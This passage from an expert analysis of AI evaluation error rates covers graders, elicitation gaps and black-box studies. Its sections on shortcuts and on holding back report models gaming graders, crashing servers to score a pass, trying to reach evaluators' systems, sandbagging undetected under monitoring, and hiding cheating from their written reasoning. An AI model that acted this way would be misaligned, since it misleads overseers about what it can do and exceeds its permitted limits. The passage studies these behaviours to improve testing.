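The 46% score probably also overstates the true success rate of the wording that produced it, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that was raised by chance. If all five wordings had a true success rate of 38%, the best of the five would still score about 44% on average. Evaluators can correct this by running the winning wording again, preferably on tasks not used to choose it, and reporting the new score.

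A developer could do the reverse by trying five wordings and publishing only the 30%. The numbers in its report would be accurate but falsely reassuring. In *Concord*, the judge made the publishers hand over their unsuccessful prompts, so a party that tests several wordings should expect its opponent to ask for all of them.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A model that solves 20 of 50 tasks scores 40%. If five of the tasks it failed are impossible because a file is missing or a server never starts, it has solved 20 of the 45 working tasks, or 44%. An answer key that marks correct answers as wrong also lowers the score. These faults make false reassurance more likely, and they lower scores more as models improve. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model that would have solved 20% of them had they worked loses 2 percentage points, and a model that would have solved all of them loses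 10.

Answer keys can be wrong surprisingly often. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed from MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. An expert should have a virologist check the answer key before presenting a virology score from such a test as a measure of biological danger.

For practical tasks, the best check for faults is to have a person solve each one on the same set-up before the test. Failing that, evaluators can examine the tasks that no model ever solves, but the scores don't show whether such a task is faulty or just hard.

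Leaked answers, by contrast, raise the score. Developers train models on web text that may include published test questions and their solutions. A model that has memorised a solution can pass without the skill the task was meant to test, so the likely error is a false alarm. To check for this, evaluators can write new tasks, keep them private, and compare the model's scores on the new and published tasks. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests memorisation, unless those tasks are harder.

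Whether memorisation counts as a fault in the test depends on what the expert claims. Working instructions for growing a virus are no less useful to the person who asked for them if the model memorised them from its training data. Memorisation makes the result misleading only if the expert also claims that the model could work out instructions for a different virus, or that the user could not easily have found the text elsewhere.

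An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up answers to the test questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the tests, performance fell by about 15%. Agents taking SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

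### Shortcuts

Looking up the answer is one of several shortcuts a model can take. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the centre's old test records for such shortcuts. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built the task. This applies even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score is equally misleading either way.

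They used an AI tool to search the transcripts. The table gives the share of all transcripts in which the model succeeded by cheating.

| Test | What the model did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found the solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Exploited a gap in the grading | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known software flaws) | Exploited a gap in the grading | 4.8% |

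In the last row, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find, and the grading program counted the crash as a success. These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. They are shares of all transcripts, including failures. If models had solved 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, a rate of 4.8% would mean that nearly a quarter of the successes were false. An expert who said that cheating affected "under 5% of the test" would understate the problem.

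The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking tasks that set limits on what the models could do. Nobody told the models to cheat, and all of them sometimes tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

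| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models.

An LLM monitor found these attempts by reading each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many attempts it missed by testing it on cases that people had identified. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts, but this is right only if it seldom flags honest runs. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, most of the flags on Claude Mythos Preview would be false, and the true rate could be lower than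 7.8%. An expert who relies on the monitor therefore needs to know its specificity as well as its miss rate.

Asking the models is not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions classed as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. Opposing counsel should therefore ask for the full record of commands and results, not just the model's explanation.

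AISI also has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This is a sensible precaution and a court should give it some weight, but it doesn't show how much cheating the reviewers miss. AISI could measure that by adding transcripts with known cheating to the ones they review, without telling them, as in a black-box study.

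NIST and AISI seem to disagree about whether better models cheat more. NIST cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common tests that nobody could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more. The difference between the experiments is important because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on a task it could solve. Impossible tasks are more useful for checking the grader, since any pass must be a false alarm.

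### What to do with a run that cheated

Evaluators who find a shortcut must decide how to score the solutions that used it. Suppose they discover that the model cheated on four of the 20 tasks it solved, and that all 50 tasks in the test work properly.

| Treatment of the four tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 16 ÷ 46 | 35% |
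| Count them as failures | 16 ÷ 50 | 32% |

Deciding how to score the four tasks where the model took a shortcut is like deciding how to score inconclusive answers in firearms studies. Counting them as successes risks a false alarm, but counting them as failures risks false reassurance, because the model might have solved them properly if the shortcut had not been there. An expert who leaves them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the four tasks again. If the developer has already retired the model, the expert should report all three scores.

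Models that take shortcuts can distort an evaluation so badly that rescoring doesn't fix it. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the testing group METR. Loopholes also distort comparisons between models because, as NIST points out, they put a model that follows the intended rules at a disadvantage. A rival model may look more capable only because it cheated more.

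A faulty task can still produce sound evidence of something else. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model tried persistently to cheat, going as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, although AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run is worthless as a measure of hacking skill, because even a perfect hacker would have failed the task. But it is still useful as a red-team finding, because it shows that the model went outside its permitted limits at least once.

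### The network that was easier to enter than intended

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. A disclosed fault in this test affects only some of the conclusions an expert could draw.

AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had no planted route and had stronger security controls. The models started on a separate machine that was connected to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, after an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

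The models were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside the network, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. According to the technical report, which Zorz (2026) quotes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI therefore treats the test as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

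This divides what an expert might say into claims that the test supports and claims that it does not:

| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Effect of the set-up error |
|---|---|
| It can take over this network from a foothold inside | Little or none |
| It can break into this network from outside and take it over | Leaves the claim unproved, with a risk of a false alarm |

The evidence from this network strongly supports the claim about a foothold. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its long-run success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The claim about an outside attack needs runs without the error. An expert might search the existing transcripts for a run in which the model got in without the extra access, and one such run would be enough to show that it can. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

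The same error makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because Sol failed with an easier start than AISI had intended and would presumably have done no better with the harder one. These failures don't prove that Sol lacks the ability. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that more time, a larger computing budget or different prompting might have changed the result.

AISI says its findings support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models' hacking ability. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A defence lawyer could object that an attack starting from a foothold is not end-to-end. The other side could answer that real attackers often get a foothold more simply, for example with a stolen password, and that the models still had to invent their own way through the defences. AISI reports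 that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. The objection still has some merit, given the criterion's narrow wording.

The institute also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might achieve more with better tools or a human helper. That is fair for an attacker who already has a foothold in this network, but not for an outside attack, because the error may have supplied a step that the models could not have managed alone.

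Zorz lists other limits that AISI disclosed, which nobody can combine into a single correction to the score. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, some built-in Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. These could have made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. The network was also smaller than most, with no cloud services or ordinary users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through.

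The 12 runs were all attempts at the same network, so even if the router had been set up perfectly, they could not show how much success varies from one network to another. This also weakens them as evidence about companies in general.

AISI also tested the models without the protections that OpenAI applies to hacking requests in public use. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. These tests are suitable evidence in a dispute over whether OpenAI should have built the model, but in a product liability suit the expert would also need tests of the released version with its safeguards on.

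Because AISI published the error, an expert can narrow their testimony before trial and still use most of the result. An expert who told the jury that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in from outside 12 times out of 12 would be claiming more than the test could show, and the other side could prove this from AISI's own report.

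## How far can a measured score fall below what the model can do?

Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks, and the tasks and grader are sound. The model can solve those 20, but it may have failed the other 30 only because the evaluators gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treated this as widely accepted in the field.

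Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the best the model could do. A developer who offers a low score as evidence of safety needs this gap to be small, but no one can tell its size from the score alone. Suppose a model scores 40% but would have scored 70% with a larger computing budget. Repeating the test a thousand times on the old budget would only make the 40% estimate more precise.

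### What each kind of effort has added

Evaluators can try to raise a model's score by improving the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more computing, letting the model try again, or training it further. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, and having several copies of it criticise one another's work. AISI says research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

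The studies by Sclar and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues showed that prompts had very uneven effects. Tools can make the difference between failure and success. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of questions rose from near zero to about two-thirds when the models could use tools. An expert who had tested them without tools would have reported that they could hardly answer these questions.

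The most detailed evidence on computing budgets and repeated attempts comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests and added the institute's earlier results from two hacking tests. They raised the budget, meaning the total tokens a model could read and write in one attempt, above the usual level. They also replaced the older parts of long attempts with summaries so the model could keep going, and let it submit up to 999 answers. The table gives the average gains on the five main tests in percentage points, except for the gain from a larger budget on HealthBench, which is in that test's own points.

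| Test | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from more submissions | Gain from ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
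| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so an expert cannot add them together. They also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

The gains from more submissions need careful interpretation because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The higher figure may suit a cyber case, since a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following advice on growing a virus may not find out for weeks. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in attempts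 without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular published tests that allowed models far more computing than evaluators usually do. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular at 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

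AISI had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the program running it. But the curves had not levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues estimated how fast each model was still improving at the highest budget, and counted anything under one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget as weak growth. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were above that threshold at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were above it at 100 million tokens.

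Low token budgets reduce scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time skilled people need for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any model used to solve each one. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an attack on a real company is likely to be a long task. A developer could measure a model's performance on short puzzles accurately and still underestimate its ability to carry out such an attack.

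The relationship between task length and token use is too rough for an evaluator to work out what budget a particular task needs. AISI says that a model needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. But it also gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for the relationship, which would mean that a task 60 times as long needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens, too small an increase to go from thousands to millions.

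An expert could also misread the institute's percentages. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software tests, whereas the table above shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The main reason is that the table starts from the largest budgets in common use, where the models had already made most of their gains. The 25% is also probably a relative increase, because AISI gives a gain of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, but the total rise on that test from 64,000 to 5 million tokens averaged only 11.9 points. If so, a model that scored 40% would reach about 50%, not 65%. An expert who testifies about a gain should state both token budgets and whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

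### Where more computing did not help

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar split within computer security, where larger budgets raised scores on a test of attacking systems but not meaningfully on a test of defending them.

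*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found less benefit from large budgets. Across ten leading models, performance levelled off as attempts got longer, and parallel attempts were of limited use because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answers. But the institute's tests used methods that summarise earlier work to save space, and this study left them out, so the levelling off may come partly from how the researchers ran the models.

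A flat curve is better evidence for a developer than a rising one, but it does not prove that the model can do no better. McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on time and turns can also flatten a curve. An opposing expert should ask which limits applied and how many attempts reached them.

### A limit that keeps the test usable

AISI summarises hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes and resemble those in the test. This estimate would be a good example for testimony to follow because it specifies the model version, token budget, success rate and kind of task.

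AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. It says that without the limit, success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate. Evaluators can't find the task length at which a model starts to fail unless it fails some tasks, and AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

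The limit is reasonable for tracking progress. But the institute expressly says that the resulting time horizon does not measure the most a model can do, so a developer who presented it that way would be misusing it.

### How often published claims leave out the details

Nobody can judge how large an elicitation gap might be without knowing which model the evaluators tested and how they ran it. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They could read the full text of about a quarter. Each percentage below covers only the papers to which that detail applied, so the reasoning-mode row excludes papers on models with no such mode.

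| Detail | Share of full texts that gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on (the model works through a problem at length before answering) | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Some papers did not identify the model they tested. The auditors judged that the best model tested in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of these papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models, so the auditors had to assume a version. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. An expert who cites such a paper to show that "AI cannot do this" may be relying on an old model tested without tools and with its reasoning switched off.

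A language model extracted the data for Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, and the papers with readable full texts were not a random sample. The two researchers stress that an omitted setting does not make a paper's result wrong. Their audit was not about dangerous capabilities, but McFadyen and colleagues found similar omissions in work closer to that subject. They checked 61 sources for the tests they used, including developers' reports and public rankings, and 42 gave no token budget. Under *Daubert*, courts consider whether standards control a technique's operation, and a court can't check whether anyone followed a standard for compute budgets if the report does not give the budget.

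### Models with a known hidden capability

For most models, nobody knows the best possible performance, so nobody can say how much of it a test brought out. Researchers have got round this by building models for which they do know. They train a model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an unsuspecting tester would see. The researchers then try to recover the ability without using the password, and measure success as follows:

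share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 85% with the password and 25% without it, a technique that raises the lower score to 70% has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75%.

Further training has been the most effective way to recover abilities that a model is hiding. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives grades, often worked too but was less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, while prompting was unreliable.

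Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the model's internal activity as it answered instead of training it. Their results depended on the model and on how the ability had been hidden.

| Models tested | Share of the hidden gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models | 94% to 101% |
| Three locked models that other researchers had built | 99%, 94% and 44% |
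| Five models whose instructions told them to answer wrongly | 24% to 100% |
| A locked model with an added defence that disrupts its internal activity | No useful recovery |

A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better after elicitation than with the password. Further training did about as well on the eleven locked models. Adding random noise to the model had worked in some earlier research but failed on all eleven.

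The experiments would not support a developer's expert who told a court that modern elicitation recovers at least 94% of a model's ability. A password lock hides an ability that is otherwise intact, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. An ordinary gap between score and ability may instead come from a missing tool or a budget that ran out. The models in these studies were also fairly small, and most of the tests had clear right answers.

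The methods that worked best also need material that evaluators may not have. Somebody must supply a correct demonstration, which could be impossible for an attack that no person or model has yet carried out. Demonstrations of other tasks did not help in the experiments by Taylor and colleagues. The technique of Le and colleagues requires examples of the same model performing honestly and access to its internals, and outside evaluators usually have neither. A testing team can still use models with a hidden ability as positive controls, but this tests only whether the team can find abilities hidden in that particular way.

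Training can also improve models that were hiding nothing, which makes it harder to tell which models were hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues gave one team five models, two of which were hiding an ability, and asked it to identify them. Without further training, the team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two that were hiding an ability and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With training, it classified two correctly. If a model's score rises after training, a plaintiff's expert may fairly say that the earlier score understated what an attacker who could do the same training could get from the model. The rise does not show that the model was hiding anything, and some of it may be new learning.

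### When the model holds back

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI said its findings about evasion came largely from tests with such instructions. In November 2026, the company reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

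A model that holds back is especially awkward for a developer's expert because it may do so only on dangerous tasks. Its good performance on harmless tasks therefore doesn't show that its score on the dangerous ones is accurate. Allowing too little time, by contrast, will probably lower scores on both kinds of task, so comparing them may expose the problem. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the test tasks, to remove any such holding back, before relying on the score. Opposing counsel should ask whether the developer did this.

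### Is the gap unknowable?

There is a simple argument that nobody can know the size of the elicitation gap. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, tool, budget and course of training, so one they did not try might always produce a higher score. The false reassurance rate of a claim that a model cannot do something is therefore unknown, and testing more tasks will not reveal it.

The argument is sound for an unconditional claim, but an expert can avoid it by saying what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. AISI already uses elicitation this way, since malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing they can afford. For example, other people could test the claim that someone with public tools, $1,000 and no ability to retrain the model would probably fail at a given task.

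In the March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so an attacker with $1,000 could make about 100 runs. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators who spend only as much as the attacker will learn very little from seeing no successes. If they see none in 100 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 runs would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this attacker's chance of success is below 10%, evaluators would need about 2,800 runs without a success, costing roughly $28,000. They would also need to date the claim, because AISI expects large budgets to become more accessible as the cost per token falls.

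Another reply is to extrapolate. In its hacking tests, AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens and 50% at about 650 million.

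An expert could measure the error of such forecasts by setting aside the results from the largest budgets, predicting them from the smaller ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. This would give a court an error rate, but only for tested budgets. The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because success rates cannot exceed 100%, and it does not account for better tools or further training. AISI still lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question.

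The remaining reply is to look back at models that evaluators later tested with more effort. AISI provides one example, a recent leading model that it does not name in the text, whose time horizon it estimated at two budgets:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Result if the danger threshold were one hour | Below it | Above it |

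A developer who had set this invented threshold and tested only with the smaller budget would have declared the model safe, and testing with the larger budget would have shown that this was wrong. In the actual measurements, the first estimate was too low by a factor of about six. If the growth was steady, each of the 4.3 doublings in budget lengthened the time horizon by about half. The factor of six is a minimum, because an even larger budget or better tools might have raised the later estimate further.

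With enough pairs like this, an expert could tell a court how far early scores have usually fallen short. Those past shortfalls would probably understate the shortfall for a new model, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing. It estimates that for the most capable models, the same increase in budget raises the time horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had earlier said that its longest hacking task was 12 hours.

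Both scores must also come from exactly the same model. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer version under the same name. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. An expert who compared the first version's failure with the second version's success would be measuring a change in the model as well as the elicitation gap. A party that expects a low score to matter at trial should therefore ask the court early to order the developer to preserve the version that produced it.

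## Can a whole evaluation be given one error rate, and would it survive a hearing?

A judge who has heard separate testimony about graders, prompts and computing budgets may well ask for one error rate for the whole evaluation. An expert can partly answer by combining the errors that evaluators have measured.

### Adding up the errors that can be measured

Suppose an expert draws 1,000 independent replies from a chatbot and an LLM judge flags 58 of them as harmful. To check the LLM judge, specialists labelled 200 replies as harmful and 200 as harmless. The LLM judge correctly classified 180 of the harmful replies (a sensitivity of 90%) and 190 of the harmless ones (a specificity of 95%).

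The raw rate is 5.8%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 4% to 7%. But a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would flag about 50 in 1,000 even if the chatbot never said anything harmful. Correcting for the grader's mistakes brings the rate down to about 0.9%.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the expert estimated three things from samples: the share of replies flagged, the specificity and the sensitivity. If the samples are independent, their variances add:

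variance = [V(flagged share) + (1 − r)² × V(specificity) + r² × V(sensitivity)] / J²

Here V is the variance of each estimate, r is the corrected rate, and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.85.

| Sample | Standard error it would cause alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies | 0.9 points | 19% |
| 200 harmless replies (specificity) | 1.8 points | 81% |
| 200 harmful replies (sensitivity) | 0.02 points | Under 0.1% |

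The combined standard error is 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 5%. A difference of two labels would noticeably change the corrected rate. It would have been zero if the LLM judge had wrongly flagged 12 of the 200 harmless replies instead of 10, and 2.1% if it had wrongly flagged 8.

The same calculation can include other measured errors. If the 1,000 replies came in related groups of five, with a design effect of 2.2, the upper limit would rise from 4.9% to 5.3%. If prompt wording also typically shifted the flagged share by 1 percentage point, the limit would be 5.9%. These additions matter little here because the uncertainty about specificity is much larger.

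The error rate that *Daubert* mentions is how often a method gives the wrong answer. An interval doesn't provide that, so the expert also needs a rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose the rule is to call the chatbot dangerous if its corrected rate is above 2%. The next table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for two chatbots, one with a true rate of 1% and the other with a true rate of 3%.

| Evidence collected | False alarm (true rate 1%) | False reassurance (true rate 3%) |
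|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies, 200 harmless labels | 31% | 31% |
| 10,000 replies, 2,000 harmless labels | 6% | 6% |

An expert could defend the second row in court, but it covers only replies to prompts like those in the test and assumes that the specialists' labels are right. The expert also can't reuse the same labels for ten chatbots and present the verdicts as ten independent results. If the labels happened to make the specificity look too low, all ten corrected rates would be too low.

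### Why the elicitation gap does not fit into the sum

The formula works for errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a result and that shrink as the sample grows. It does not work for a shortfall in elicitation, which can only make a capability score too low and does not shrink with more runs.

Evaluators can treat their tasks as a sample from many similar tasks, but they chose their prompts, tools and budget, usually as the best they could manage in the time. Those choices aren't a random sample of all the efforts an attacker might make, so there is also no variance to enter in the formula.

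Suppose a model scores 40% on tasks it attempts once each. If the expert leaves out the gap between that score and the best score the model could achieve, a larger test makes the ordinary 95% interval less likely to contain the best score.

| Elicitation gap | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 5 points | 89% | 37% |
| 10 points | 70% | 0.5% |
| 20 points | 18% | Almost never |

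The bigger test's interval is narrower but centered on the wrong value. An expert who knew that the gap was at most 15 points could extend the top of the interval by 15 points, but nobody has established such a maximum for a leading model. An expert could instead assign probabilities to gaps of different sizes. The result would look like a measurement but depend mainly on the expert's opinion, and opposing counsel would ask what that opinion was based on. The best answer would be a record of the same gap in earlier models.

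### Testing the testers

One way around this is a black-box study, which forensic scientists use to count examiners' mistakes without adding up the errors from each cause. To run one on AI evaluators, organisers could have several teams test a collection of models without telling them which ones the organisers knew had the capability. The count of misses would include those caused by any form of weak elicitation.

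The nearest thing so far is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers had to pick out the two models in five that were hiding an ability. Two teams of three or four people took part, one preparing the models and the other testing them, and a referee enforced the rules. The rules defined both kinds of model, which gave the organisers known answers. A model hiding an ability had to score at least 10 points higher on some test when given its password, and the difference had to be statistically significant and reproducible by others. Each of the other models could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from.

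The testers had 160 person-hours for the first round and 80 for the second, in which they could also train the models. They had done fairly well in an easier practice game. In the real game, the opposing team trained innocent models to have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and trained the guilty ones to imitate a weaker model.

In the first round, the testers raised three false alarms and missed one problem. That gives a false alarm rate of 100%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 100%, and a false reassurance rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (counting the practice game) and one team of testers are too few to estimate error rates. The opponents were also trying to fool the testers, so even a larger version would measure how testers perform against a dishonest developer, not an honest one whose evaluators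 ran out of time.

A study for use in court would need more models. Suppose the organisers can pay for 60 tests of models that have the capability, the teams find it in every test, and half the variation in results comes from differences between models.

| Models with the capability | Teams testing each | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16% |
| 20 | 3 | 10% |
| 60 | 1 | 5% |

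Spreading the tests over more models gives a tighter limit on the error rate, but if each model gets only one team, the organisers will struggle to tell whether errors come from a poor team or a difficult model. In the first Ames study, five examiners made nearly all the false matches, so a court would want results for each team. Three teams per model seems a reasonable compromise.

The study would also need about 60 tests of models that lack the capability. At the auditing game's pace of 48 person-hours per model, 120 tests would take about 5,800 hours, or three years of one person's work. This is modest compared with the cost of a lawsuit over frontier AI. Building the models would be harder. Password-locked models could serve as positive controls, though they may be unusually easy to unlock. For a dangerous skill, the negative controls would have to be models so weak, or so thoroughly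 stripped of the relevant training data, that nobody doubts they lack the ability, but weak models make the test too easy.

The organisers should also apply the lessons of the firearms studies. They should decide in advance how to count "inconclusive" results, report the teams that drop out and, if possible, include the control models in the teams' ordinary work without telling them, so that the teams don't take special care.

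Joint tests by national AI institutes can show how much results vary between laboratories. In a pilot in November 2024, for example, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to make things up. But nobody knew the right answers beforehand, so such tests can't show which laboratory was wrong. Disagreement gives only a minimum error rate. If two institutes each classified the same 20 models as dangerous or not and disagreed on four, at least four of their 40 verdicts, or 10%, would be wrong. Even if they agreed on all 20, they could have made the same mistakes.

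### From one model to the next

If a good study existed and had found one miss in 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 0.1% to 25%. That interval assumes the next model is like the previous 20, but it probably differs in several ways. Newer models gain more from large computing budgets, graders make different mistakes with different models, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

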